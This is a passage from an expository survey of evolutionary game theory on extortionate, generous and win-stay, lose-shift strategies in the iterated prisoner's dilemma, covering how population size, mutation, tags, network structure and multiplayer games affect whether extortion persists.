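\end{aligned}$$

The payoffs of each pairing haven't changed, but the extortioners are now ahead. Only one of a win-stay, lose-shift player's four opponents is of its own kind, while two of an extortioner's four opponents are win-stay, lose-shift players it can exploit.

With χ = 100, the formula gives a threshold of 101 players, above which a lone newcomer playing win-stay, lose-shift starts out ahead of the extortioners. But the strategy can succeed in much smaller populations. In a population of ten, with the same 40% share, it earns more than extortion, 0.67 to 0.50. A lone newcomer among nine extortioners earns less than they do, 0.01 to 0.13. With s = 1, so small a gap hardly affects who copies whom, and the newcomer has a 14% chance of taking over the population, higher than a neutral newcomer's. With s = 100,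 the same gap reduces that chance to about one in 800,000. The population size at which extortion fails therefore depends on both χ and how strongly players respond to payoff differences.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund explain in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), the preprint of their 2013 paper, that a player's success in a small population depends on how its payoff compares with the others'. They connect this with the evolution of spite, which means accepting a loss in order to harm others. Suppose a player gives up 1 point to make one opponent lose 3. In a population of N, this lowers the other players' average payoff by 3/(N − 1). That is 1.5 points in a population of three, so the player gains on the others, but only 0.75 in a population of five, so it falls behind. An extortioner also keeps its partners' payoffs low, which improves its relative position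 more when there are fewer players.

Hilbe and colleagues tested this explanation by letting players meet themselves with probability 1/N. Even a lone extortioner then sometimes gets the zero payoff that two extortioners give each other. In the five-player example, the averages become 0.81 and 0.45, the same as in the infinite population. In simulations with self-play, selection no longer favoured extortioners in small populations, and they became negligible once there were more than five players. Strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift did well at every size. Real people and animals don't play against themselves, so these simulations test the mechanism and don't describe an actual population. They are good evidence that small populations help extortioners mainly because extortioners meet their own strategy less often there.

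### When any memory-one strategy can appear

The five strategies in the table are a small selection, and extortion might have done better against others. Hilbe and colleagues therefore simulated populations in which any memory-one strategy could arise by mutation. Mutations were rare, and each new strategy consisted of four random numbers between 0 and 1. They tested 10 million new strategies at each of a range of population sizes from 2 to 100, with b = 3, c = 1 and strong selection (s = 100).

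Randomly generated strategies are almost never exact extortioners, so the simulations measured the share of time the population spent within a distance of 0.1 of one in the four-dimensional space of strategies. A strategy that differs from Bea's in a single probability, by less than 0.1, is that close. Hilbe and colleagues compared this share of time with the share of all memory-one strategies that lie within the same distance of an extortioner. The two would match if payoffs made no difference, so selection favours extortion if the share of time is larger.

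Extortion did well in very small populations but not in those with more than about ten players. The same was true of equalizers and of zero-determinant strategies as a whole. Average payoffs rose with population size, from well below the payoff of full cooperation to close to it.

Extortion fails in large populations largely because they stay close to win-stay, lose-shift. With more than 20 players, the population spent over 98% of its time within a distance of 0.5 of that strategy, a region that contains only about 2% of all memory-one strategies. No zero-determinant strategy lies in that region; the nearest one, which tosses a coin every round, is at a distance of 1. A population near win-stay, lose-shift therefore can't also be near extortion.

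In their preprint, Hilbe and colleagues found the decline of extortioners in large populations easier to explain than that of equalizers, which were also common in small populations and rare in large ones. In the published paper, they explain that both kinds of strategy earn less when they meet their own kind than they would from full cooperation. This makes them vulnerable to any strategy that cooperates fully with itself. Conclusions about zero-determinant strategies as a class can also have exceptions, such as the generous ones.

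Extortion still lost its advantage in larger populations when Hilbe and colleagues raised the benefit b from 3 to 4 and 5, and when they varied the strength of selection from 1 to 100. The loss was sharper when selection was strong. The results were qualitatively the same when they replaced imitation with the Wright–Fisher process, in which a new generation replaces the old one all at once and strategies with higher payoffs leave more descendants.

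The population size at which selection stopped favouring extortioners depended on the payoffs. With the conventional values (5, 3, 1, 0), selection favoured them in populations of up to about 20. Win-stay, lose-shift is weaker in that game because a defector earns an average of 3 a round against it, as much as two win-stay, lose-shift players earn from each other. Players evolved to cooperate after mutual defection only about 67% of the time, compared with 90% in the donation game, which gave defectors less to exploit. Payoffs still became high as populations grew, but extortioners persisted at larger population sizes than in the donation game.

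The critical size therefore depends on the game, how new strategies are generated and the strength of selection, and "about ten" applies to only one combination of these. In all the variations with b = 3 or more, b was also more than twice c, so these runs don't show what happens to extortioners if win-stay, lose-shift is too weak to take over. The payoffs would still put extortioners at a disadvantage in that case, because they still earn nothing from each other.

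### A test with a thousand players

Adami and Hintze reached a similar conclusion independently, with the conventional payoffs and a different model. Most of their simulations involved an equalizer, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent to 2 points a round. The equalizer earns about 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift, so it wins every long match. But two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two equalizers earn only 2 each.

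The first analysis used the replicator equations, which describe an infinite population where a strategy's share grows if the strategy earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. Win-stay, lose-shift eliminated the equalizer in every case, even when it started with only 10% of the population.

An infinite population of players who meet endlessly is an idealization, so Adami and Hintze also simulated 1,024 individual players. In every update, each player made one move against each of eight others, and offspring of successful players replaced the 0.1% of the population that died. A pair played about 500 moves on average before one of them died. The equalizer started with 40% of the population in one set of runs and 60% in another. Averaged over 40 runs, its share followed much the same course as in the equations, and win-stay, lose-shift took over.

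The equalizer beat some opponents, including a forgiving strategy that Adami and Hintze call the general cooperator, which cooperates 93.5% of the time after mutual cooperation and 42% of the time after mutual defection. Because the general cooperator sometimes defects, it earns 2.11 against itself, while the equalizer earns 2.125 against it. If players never changed strategy at random, the equalizer would win this contest.

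The equalizer lost even that advantage when mutation was possible. Adami and Hintze started 40 runs with 1,024 equalizers each and gave each of a player's probabilities a 1% chance of changing at random in each offspring. After about 500 generations, they picked a survivor in each run and traced its ancestors back to the start. Along these lines of descent, the equalizers had turned into the general cooperator. A random change to an equalizer nearly always produces something that isn't an equalizer, so the strategy can't maintain itself even where it would win without mutation.

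Their case against extortioners rests on a calculation instead of a simulation. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers can't displace it once everybody uses it. In a population of extortioners, everyone earns P, which is 1 with these payoffs. A newcomer who always cooperates earns about 1.91 if χ is 3, and more than 1 for any finite χ, so no extortionate strategy is stable. This calculation assumes a very large population, where the extortioners' occasional meetings with the newcomer hardly raise their average. With N players, the threshold of 1 + χ applies, so their result is compatible with extortion surviving in tiny populations. They also point out that extortioners could escape the problem by recognising and sparing each other, which a later section discusses.

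### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Although extortioners don't last in large populations, they can help cooperative strategies get started there. Hilbe and colleagues compare them to a catalyst.

Win-stay, lose-shift has difficulty invading a population of defectors. Its users earn less than the defectors if they make up less than half of a large population, as the earlier example with always-defect showed. Under the imitation rule with s = 1, a single win-stay, lose-shift player takes over a population of 100 defectors about once in 16 million attempts.

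An extortioner can invade a population of defectors much more easily, because it earns the same as they do. Its share of the population drifts up and down by chance, and it takes over once in 100 attempts, like any neutral newcomer.

Extortioners and defectors respond differently when someone cooperates. Win-stay, lose-shift earns 0.42 from each extortioner. In a large population of extortioners and defectors, a newcomer who plays win-stay, lose-shift therefore does better than both when extortioners make up more than about 54% of the population. In a population of 100 made up entirely of extortioners, the newcomer has a 35% chance of taking over. Defectors can't easily return after such a takeover, because win-stay, lose-shift players earn more from each other than a defector earns from them.

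This detour makes a large difference over time. If new strategies appear rarely and only defection and win-stay, lose-shift are possible, the population spends about 88% of its time defecting, whatever its size. If extortioners with χ = 2 are also possible, a population of 10 plays win-stay, lose-shift about 40% of the time, and a population of 100 more than 99.9%. Small populations benefit less because they more often drift back from cooperation to defection by chance.

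Hilbe and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with frequent mutation, where one player in twenty picked a new strategy at random. In a typical run with 100 players, a population with only defectors and win-stay, lose-shift remained stuck in defection. When extortioners could also appear, they spread among the defectors by drift, and win-stay, lose-shift then replaced them. Adding always-cooperate helped extortioners slightly, because they could exploit it, but they were never the most common strategy.

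A population that can produce tit-for-tat doesn't need extortioners to get out of defection. Like extortion, tit-for-tat earns nothing against defectors, but it earns something against itself, so selection favours it once at least two players use it. With the same payoffs and s = 1, a single tit-for-tat player replaces 100 defectors about 7% of the time, compared with 1% for an extortioner. Hilbe and colleagues also found that tit-for-tat was a slightly better catalyst than extortion in their simulations.

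### Rare and frequent mutation

Much of this evidence comes from models with rare mutation. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) relaxed that assumption in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*. They confirmed that strategies with a one-round memory normally need b to be more than twice c to reach high levels of cooperation, but found that with intermediate mutation rates, cooperation can thrive even if b is only slightly larger than c.

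Population size matters here too. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated far larger populations, of up to 100,000 players, by having each player choose one random partner in each generation instead of playing everybody. With 100 players and one mutation per 10,000 updates, payoffs remained low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 players and one mutation per 100 updates, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried. In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation remained high in the donation game even when the cost of a favour to the giver was 99.7% of its benefit to the recipient.

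To see why size mattered, Nowak measured how long populations stayed cooperative or uncooperative in donation games where the cost was nearly as high as the benefit. More frequent mutation shortened the periods of defection at every size, because they can't end until something like tit-for-tat appears. Cooperation usually ends when players gradually become too lenient and defectors move in. In a population of 100, extra mutation made this happen sooner, but in populations of 500 or 1,000 it maintained a variety of reciprocating strategies, which slowed the drift towards leniency, so cooperation lasted at least as long as before. Too much mutation destroyed cooperation at every size.

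Nowak didn't count extortioners, but a population at maximum payoff can't contain many players who demand much more than an equal share, because every game with such a player falls short of full cooperation. His results therefore agree with the earlier finding that extortion does worse in larger populations, and they extend it to games in which win-stay, lose-shift can't hold off defectors. However, the results depend on how new strategies arise. In most of his simulations, two thirds of a mutant's probabilities were set almost exactly to 0 or 1. When he drew all the probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, as Hilbe and colleagues had done, far fewer games reached the maximum payoff.

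## Which strategies take extortion's place?

In a large population, extortioners fail because they earn nothing from each other. Generous players cooperate fully with each other but never win a match, because they bear the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) worked out how generous a population can be before other strategies gain an advantage in it.

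In the donation game, the simplest generous players return every favour and forgive a fixed share of refusals. Bea's generous counterpart, with χ = 2, forgives two in seven refusals.

### How much generosity a population can afford

Suppose everyone plays the same generous strategy until one player switches to another. If the newcomer earns R − d from a resident, the resident earns R − χd. If d were negative, both players would earn more than R, which is impossible. Residents earn R from each other, and newcomers earn at most R from each other.

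The most dangerous newcomers are those who do earn R from each other. If they make up a share z of a large population, they average R − (1 − z)d and the residents average R − zχd. The newcomers are ahead only if

$$z > \frac{1}{1+\chi}$$

They need more than 40% of the population when χ = 1.5 but only 20% when χ = 4, which they are more likely to reach by chance.

Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no newcomer has more than the neutral chance, 1/N, of replacing it. They assume weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a slight influence on who copies whom. Write $\pi_{XY}$ for the payoff that a newcomer X earns from a resident Y, and so on. The resident strategy is then robust against X if

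$$(N-2)\,\pi_{XX} + (2N-1)\,\pi_{XY} \;\le\; (N+1)\,\pi_{YX} + 2(N-2)\,\pi_{YY}$$

For large N, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average payoffs when newcomers make up a third of the population. A generous strategy therefore passes if 1/(1 + χ) is at least 1/3, which means that χ is at most 2. For smaller N, put R, R − d and R − χd into the inequality. The R terms cancel, and what remains is

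$$\chi \le \frac{2N-1}{N+1}$$

Stewart and Plotkin's χ is the reciprocal of the one used here, so they write the limit as χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1). For N = 100, their χ must be at least 101/199, or about 0.51, and the χ used here can be at most 1.97. The next table expresses this limit as the largest share of refusals that a simple generous player can overlook when b = 3 and c = 1.

| Population size | Largest robust χ | Refusals overlooked |
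|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.73 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.97 | 28% |
| Limit for large populations | 2 | 29% |

The generous strategies that succeed are therefore fairly strict, since they punish at least seven in ten refusals. Bea's generous counterpart, with χ = 2, is slightly too lenient to succeed in any finite population.

A newcomer that holds back against residents but cooperates with its own kind threatens such a population more than a constant defector does. If χ = 1.5, a defector earns about 0.55 a round from each resident and nothing from other defectors, while residents earn 2 from each other. A longer memory might help the newcomer tell residents from its own kind, but the derivation already allows for this. It assumes only that newcomers can't earn more than R from each other, which is true however much they remember.

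Generous strategies can also displace extortionate ones. A generous player with χ = 1.5 earns 0.5 a round against Bea the extortioner, who earns 1. In a large population of extortioners, the newcomer still does better than the extortioners, who earn 0 from each other, and the gap widens as generous players start to meet. Stewart and Plotkin proved that under weak selection, in any population of more than two, a robust generous strategy is more likely than a neutral mutant to replace any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't fully cooperate with itself.

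### What the simulations found

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players, with b = 3 and c = 1, to see whether populations evolve in this direction. Each population began with an extortionate strategy, and mutation could introduce only zero-determinant strategies. The average payoff residents earned from each other rose from 0 towards 2, the payoff for full cooperation.

They then let any memory-one strategy arise, as Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund had done, and followed each population until 10 million mutants had taken over. Zero-determinant strategies as a whole were again rare in large populations, but selection strongly favoured the robust generous ones except in very small populations. Populations spent over 100 times longer within a distance of 0.05 of such a strategy than they would have if payoffs made no difference.

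By a rough calculation, only about 0.1% of all memory-one strategies lie that close to a robust generous one, so a hundredfold excess means the population spent about a tenth of its time near generous strategies. That is remarkably high for such a small group, but the population still spent most of its time at other strategies.

Further simulations tested a short list of familiar strategies in populations of 2 to 1,000 players. Defectors tended to dominate the smallest populations, while generous strategies and win-stay, lose-shift did well in larger ones. Which of these did best depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the other strategies on the list. Generous strategies did particularly well when mutations were fairly common.

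### Good strategies, partners and rivals

Generosity is one way to keep cooperation stable between two players. The mathematician Ethan Akin described all the memory-one strategies that can do this. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) calls a strategy "good" if it keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation and no opponent can earn R or more from it unless both players earn exactly R. If both players use good strategies and begin by cooperating, neither can gain by switching strategies. An opponent who pushes a good player's payoff below R also earns less than R.

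The counting argument that produced the two-to-one split can also show which strategies are good. If Bea always cooperates after mutual cooperation ($p_R = 1$), the identity becomes

$$(1-p_S)\,v_S = p_T\,v_T + p_P\,v_P$$

Ann earns more than R only in rounds where Bea cooperates and Ann defects, and $v_S$ is the share of those rounds. The identity means that Ann can't have many of them without also spending time in mutual defection or in rounds where Bea exploits her. Ann's average differs from R by

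$$(T-R)\,v_S - (R-S)\,v_T - (R-P)\,v_P$$

Substituting for $v_S$ shows that Ann can't come out ahead if

$$\frac{T-R}{R-S}\,p_T < 1-p_S \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{T-R}{R-P}\,p_P < 1-p_S$$

Akin proved that every good strategy satisfies both conditions. The right-hand side of each is Bea's chance of retaliating after Ann exploits her. The more readily Bea cooperates again after exploiting Ann or after mutual defection, the more reliably she must retaliate.

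With b = 3 and c = 1, the conditions are $p_T/3 < 1-p_S$ and $p_P/2 < 1-p_S$. Win-stay, lose-shift satisfies them because it always retaliates when its cooperation is met with defection. A player who always cooperates after the opponent cooperates, and who forgives fewer than two-thirds of the opponent's defections, also satisfies them. Always-cooperate fails because it never retaliates. With the conventional payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0), win-stay, lose-shift just misses being good, because a constant defector earns R against it and leaves it with only 0.5.

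Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) later called strategies of this kind partners in *Partners or rivals?*, and contrasted them with competitive strategies, which never earn less than the opponent. In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) call the competitive strategies rivals. These include always-defect and the extortioners. Many other strategies are neither partners nor rivals, such as always-cooperate, which never earns more than its opponent and doesn't punish exploitation.

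If the game has a finite expected length, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival. A partner must never be the first to defect, or it would lose some of the gains from cooperating with another partner. A rival must never be the first to cooperate, because the opponent might defect in that round and the game might then end. Two rivals therefore defect in every round. Tit-for-tat can be both only in an endless game where the first round doesn't matter and nobody makes mistakes.

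According to the 2018 review, simulated populations spend a disproportionate amount of time close to partner and rival strategies, even though a randomly generated strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move has no chance of being exactly either one. Rivals do better in small populations and short games, while partners do better when populations are large, cooperation brings large benefits and mistakes are rare.

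### Can anything replace win-stay, lose-shift?

Researchers disagree about which partner strategy wins. In the simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, large populations stayed close to win-stay, lose-shift. Stewart and Plotkin say that win-stay, lose-shift is not robust and identify another strategy that selection favours instead.

Hilbe and colleagues measured how much time populations spent near win-stay, lose-shift when new strategies arose at random, which is different from testing robustness. A strategy is robust only if no other strategy, however rarely it arises, has a better than neutral chance of replacing it. Stewart and Plotkin's own simulations also strongly favoured strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift.

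The strength of selection matters too. Suppose a newcomer always defects against win-stay, lose-shift players but cooperates fully with its own kind. With b = 3 and c = 1, it earns 1.5 against a resident, who gets −0.5. A lone newcomer therefore earns well below the 2 that residents earn from each other. But compared with full cooperation, each meeting lowers the resident's payoff five times as much as the newcomer's. In a large population, newcomers earn more than residents once they make up more than a sixth of the players.

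Under weak selection, they can get that far by chance. In a population of 100 with s = 0.01, a single such newcomer takes over about 1.2% of the time, slightly more than the neutral 1%. With s = 1, the newcomers' lower payoffs while they are rare hurt them more, and the chance falls to 0.13%. Hilbe and colleagues used s = 100 in their main simulations, which makes such a takeover practically impossible.

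This also explains why Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak can count win-stay, lose-shift as a partner and report that all partners are robust in very large populations with endless games. No newcomer can earn more than R from a partner, so none starts with the advantage it would need under strong selection. Selection strength doesn't fully explain the disagreement, however, because Stewart and Plotkin also found strategies that could outcompete win-stay, lose-shift under strong selection and with more frequent mutation. Win-stay, lose-shift seems to be very common but not unbeatable in these models, at least when b is more than twice c.

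### How cooperation breaks down

Robustness protects generous players only from newcomers with an advantage. A neutral strategy can still spread by luck, and always-cooperate is neutral in a generous population because everyone cooperates and earns R.

In a large population of generous players with χ = 1.5, a defector earns about 0.55 from each generous player but 3 from each unconditional cooperator. If unconditional cooperators drift up to about 59% of the population, a defector averages more than the 2 that residents earn and starts to spread.

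In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found that this shift from extortion to generosity is one half of a cycle. Generous strategies give way to altruistic ones, which give way to defection. Extortioners then act as the catalyst described earlier, and generosity returns. When they prevented strategies close to extortion from arising, simulated populations became less cooperative at every size.

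Their mathematical model describes each player by two numbers. The baseline, κ, is the payoff that a strategy earns against itself. The slope, σ, is the change in the opponent's payoff for each point that the player gains, so it is 1/χ for extortioners and generous players. A player with these numbers enforces

$$\pi_{\text{opponent}} - \kappa = \sigma\,(\pi_{\text{own}} - \kappa)$$

Suppose everyone in a large population has the same κ and σ, and a mutant appears with the same slope but a baseline higher by Δ. Solving the two players' equations together shows that the mutant earns κ + σΔ/(1 + σ) against a resident, while residents earn κ from each other. In a population of extortioners with χ = 2, for example, a mutant who raises the baseline by 0.3 earns 0.1 more than residents earn from each other.

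If the slope σ is positive, mutants with higher baselines earn more than the residents, so the population moves towards full cooperation. If σ is negative, as it is for unconditional strategies, mutants with lower baselines earn more, and the population moves towards defection. A mutant who changes only the slope earns exactly what the residents earn, so the slope can drift. Extortioners and generous players both have positive slopes, so an extortionate population can evolve into a cooperative one.

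These equations assume that each mutant differs only slightly from its parent. In simulations with that restriction, populations could remain stuck at low payoffs for a long time, even though a very different strategy would have allowed them to escape immediately. When mutants could differ greatly from their parents, populations became more cooperative overall.

The model behind this cycle also keeps the game's payoffs fixed. In *Collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), Stewart and Plotkin let payoffs evolve along with strategies. When players could offer larger benefits only at a larger cost to themselves, cooperation often collapsed. Average payoffs could fall even as the reward for mutual cooperation rose.

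A larger reward for mutual cooperation can be harder to protect. If the benefit b rises from 3 to 5 and the cost c rises from 1 to 2.75, mutual cooperation pays 2.25 a round instead of 2. But a constant defector now earns 2.5 a round against win-stay, lose-shift, up from 1.5, which is more than the 2.25 that two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn together. The success of cooperative strategies in large populations therefore depends on the cost of cooperating staying low compared with its benefit.

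### What tournaments add

In Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, a generous zero-determinant strategy scored higher than every other entry, including tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. The extortioner came second to last. Hilbe and colleagues also found that extortion earned less than generosity in experiments with people.

A tournament's result depends on which strategies are included. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed Axelrod's first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and how the winner was chosen. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test because its field is much larger, with 204 strategies from a public software library matched under the conventional payoffs.

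| Rank | Strategy | Points per round | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best trained program | 2.94 | 23% |
| 4 | Trained program with one-round memory | 2.91 | 21% |
| 31 | Generous zero-determinant strategy | 2.72 | 0% |
| 69 | Tit-for-tat | 2.64 | 0% |
| 88 | Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.62 | 10% |
| 200 | Extortioner, χ = 2 | 1.82 | 85% |
| 203 | Always-defect | 1.81 | 93% |

Two other extortioners, with χ = 4 and χ = 3, came 201st and 202nd. A second generous strategy came 45th. The fixed generous rules did far better than the fixed extortionate ones. Trained programs did better still, but they had an advantage because researchers had trained them to maximise their scores.

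Knight and colleagues also examined whether the successful programs ever practised extortion. Because a program with a long memory doesn't have four fixed probabilities, they counted how often it cooperated after each of the four outcomes in a match and measured how far those frequencies were from the nearest extortionate strategy. This measurement requires a long match. In a 20-round example, a χ = 2 extortioner whose true probabilities were (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) appeared to be playing (1, 1/5, 3/8, 0). For the tournaments, they ran 2,000 rounds per match and repeated every match 60 times.

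The highest-scoring programs didn't extort each other, but they behaved like extortioners towards some low-ranking opponents, which complicates the idea that generosity simply replaces extortion. Players that extorted everybody, including other extortioners, scored badly, while the best programs extorted only opponents who gave in. When Knight and colleagues put the tournament payoffs into the replicator equations, 39 strategies each ended with more than 1% of the population, and the two top-scoring programs had the largest shares.

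A longer memory isn't essential for a high score, since one of the trained programs came fourth with a one-round memory, but it may help a strategy cope with mistakes. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) describes a supercomputer search among strategies that remember three rounds and never choose at random. A tiny fraction of them were both partners and rivals in an endless game even when players sometimes made mistakes, whereas tit-for-tat is both only when nobody makes mistakes.

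One of these strategies, CAPRI, outperformed its competitors in simulated populations under a wide range of conditions. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* argues that such strategies are robust at any population size and however small the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost. The earlier calculation makes the claim about population size plausible. A rival never earns less than a newcomer when the two meet, so even newcomers who cooperate fully with each other must make up at least half the population before they can pull ahead. The same holds in small populations, where ordinary generous players are vulnerable because they let their opponents out-earn them.

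## When can extortion last in a large population?

Extortion fails in large populations if anyone can meet anyone and players use the same rule with everybody. Extortioners do better if something keeps them apart or lets them recognise each other. The results are different again in games with more than two players.

### Two populations that adapt at different speeds

Buyers trade with sellers, not with other buyers, so even if every buyer used Bea's rule, no buyer would face it. Hilbe and colleagues mention the same arrangement between old and young, rulers and subjects, and a host species and the symbionts living inside it. Because extortioners on the same side never meet each other, extortion can spread there even in a large population.

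Extortion doesn't last if both sides adapt at the same speed. Once the sellers have learned to cooperate, an extortionate buyer with χ = 2 averages 2.29 a round, but a buyer who always defects averages 3, so buyers begin to copy the defectors. A cooperating seller earns 1.14 from each extortioner and loses 1 to each defector, while a defecting seller earns 0 from both. When more than about 53% of the buyers defect, the sellers do better by defecting too, and once they do, neither side earns anything.

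Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion can last if the extortioners' side adapts much more slowly than the other side. They simulated 40 hosts, each with its own 20 symbionts, playing the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Everyone began as an unconditional cooperator. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaced a random member of its own species. A new symbiont stayed with its parent's host, while a new host took its symbionts from other hosts. Mutations slightly altered one of a player's four probabilities.

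In a run where hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both ended up always defecting. In another run, the symbionts evolved 200 times as fast as the hosts. They gained at first by no longer cooperating with hosts that still helped them. Then the hosts evolved extortion, and the symbionts went back to cooperating. The hosts' average payoff rose above 2, the payoff of full cooperation, while the symbionts' fell close to 0. On average, the hosts' surplus was more than ten times the symbionts'.

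The symbionts do badly because they respond so quickly. A host that gives up extortion and always defects earns 3 a round while its symbionts still cooperate. But the symbionts evolve for 200 generations in one host generation, so they soon stop cooperating, and the host then earns nothing. With χ = 2, a host earns more by defecting than by extorting only if the symbionts keep cooperating for more than 76% of its life. That can easily happen if both species evolve equally fast, and the hosts then evolve to defect.

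Fast-evolving symbionts also make extortion profitable. Under an extortionate host, symbionts that cooperate more earn more, so they spread within the host's lifetime and increase the host's payoff. Hilbe and colleagues compare this to mechanism design, in which someone chooses the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce the outcome the designer wants, although the hosts don't plan the outcome.

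Biologists call this the Red King effect, a term that Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann introduced in 2003. It contrasts with the Red Queen effect, an arms race in which each species must keep evolving just to match the other. A slowly evolving host resembles Press and Dyson's extortioner who sets a strategy and then stops watching the game. The host can't concede within a symbiont's lifetime, so the symbiont gains nothing by refusing. A later section covers whether slow learning gives trained programs a similar advantage.

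The evidence for the host–symbiont result is thin. Hilbe and colleagues show one run for each speed and describe both as typical, so it is unclear how large the difference in speed has to be. Hosts and symbionts also faced the same costs and benefits, which is unlikely in nature or in trade. Dimou and McAvoy have since worked out which payoff relations a player can enforce when costs and benefits differ between players, but they analysed single pairs rather than evolving populations.

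### Extortioners who spare each other

Within a single population, extortioners could get similar protection by recognising each other. Adami and Hintze considered players who carry a tag, cooperate with anyone who has the same tag, and use a zero-determinant strategy on everyone else. Their example is the equalizer described earlier, with the conventional payoffs. It loses to always-defect without tags, but tags let two equalizers earn 3 from each other instead of 2, and equalizers then drive out the defectors if they start with more than 20% of the population.

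By the same reasoning, extortioners benefit even more. When b = 3 and c = 1, tagged extortioners with χ = 2 earn more than their rivals only if their share of a large population exceeds the threshold shown in the next table.

| Rival strategy | Share that tagged extortioners must exceed |
|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 0% |
| Always-defect | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 42% |
| Defectors who cooperate with their own kind | 50% |

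Tags also make greedier extortion more effective. With χ = 10, tagged extortioners need to make up only 33% of the population to do better than win-stay, lose-shift players, because they take more from those players and still cooperate fully with each other.

The defectors in the last row also recognise their own kind, so the larger group wins. Adami and Hintze's equalizer needs more than 69% of the population to beat such defectors.

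Tags stop working when other players fake them. A newcomer who copies the tag and always defects earns 3 a round from each tagged extortioner, while the extortioners earn only 2 from each other. Even an unconditional cooperator gains by copying the tag, because she then earns 2 from each extortioner instead of 1.14. The extortioners would have to keep agreeing on new tags, so Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived.

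Players might instead recognise each other by how they play, which Adami and Hintze say requires a memory longer than one round. Mimics could evolve here too, by playing enough like extortioners that real extortioners don't extort them.

All of this rests on calculations from payoffs, since Adami and Hintze didn't simulate populations in which tags evolve. Hilbe and colleagues add that a tag is an extra trait that has to evolve before it can help anyone. Two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, don't need tags, because a seller can't pass as a buyer.

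### Players who meet only their neighbours

In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) gave each player a fixed set of opponents. They used a square grid, where players meet only their neighbors, and a network in which a few players have many more connections than the rest. Each player had three possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, or extort. Whether extortion lasted depended on how players changed strategy.

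When players imitated their neighbours, extortion did badly. If cooperating took a small enough sacrifice for cooperators to survive among defectors, the extortioners always died out. If the sacrifice was larger, the cooperators disappeared. The remaining extortioners and defectors earned nothing from each other, and the defectors usually took over because they had become more numerous while there were still cooperators to exploit. Adami and Hintze had argued that extortion should do badly when offspring settle near their parents, because extortioners soon have to play each other.

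Szolnoki and Perc also tried a rule in which a player picks another strategy at random, works out what it would earn against the current neighbours, and switches if that is more than the player earns now. They call this "myopic best response" because players ignore how their neighbours might react. Under this rule, both extortion and cooperation persisted.

The donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and χ = 2 shows why the two rules differ. A player surrounded by extortioners earns 0 from each if she extorts and 1.14 if she cooperates. If she can calculate this, she cooperates, but if she can only imitate, she has only extortioners to copy. A player surrounded by cooperators earns 2.29 from each if she extorts and 2 if she cooperates. Players who calculate therefore tend to differ from their neighbours. When Szolnoki and Perc left out defection, extortioners and cooperators formed a chessboard pattern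 on the grid, so extortioners rarely played each other.

Defection breaks up this pattern, because a player surrounded by cooperators earns 3 from each by defecting. The neighbours then stop cooperating, and everyone in that area soon earns nothing. Defectors there can become extortioners without earning less. Where extortioners cluster, cooperating becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle restarts. Szolnoki and Perc compare extortion to a Trojan horse that lets cooperators into an area full of defectors.

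Szolnoki and Perc set the benefit of a favour at 1 more than its cost. Cooperation died out once the cost reached 0.09 if the population had only cooperators and defectors, but some survived even at a cost of 1 when it also had extortioners with χ = 1.5. The results were similar on both kinds of network, as long as χ was not too large.

Szolnoki and Perc describe extortion as evolutionarily stable under this rule, which seems too strong. Defection earns at least as much as extortion against each of the three strategies, so extortion is never the single best reply. Extortion persists because players compare only one alternative at a time and because it ties with defection wherever nobody cooperates. Szolnoki and Perc also left out tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and generous strategies, which replace extortion in well-mixed populations. Later work, such as *The evolutionary extortion game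 of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, covers networks in which one link can join several players.

### Games with more than two players

Eight families maintaining a playground together can illustrate what economists call a public goods game. Each family can contribute 1 point. The contributions double in value, and all eight families share the result equally, including those that gave nothing. If everyone contributes, each family comes out 1 point ahead. But a family gets back only 0.25 points from its own contribution, so each is tempted to let the others contribute.

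In *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) proved that zero-determinant strategies exist in all repeated symmetric social dilemmas, with any number of players. In these games, the equivalent of tit-for-tat is to contribute with a probability equal to the share of the other players who contributed in the previous round. A player who does this always gets the average payoff of the others. An extortioner's surplus is χ times the others' average surplus.

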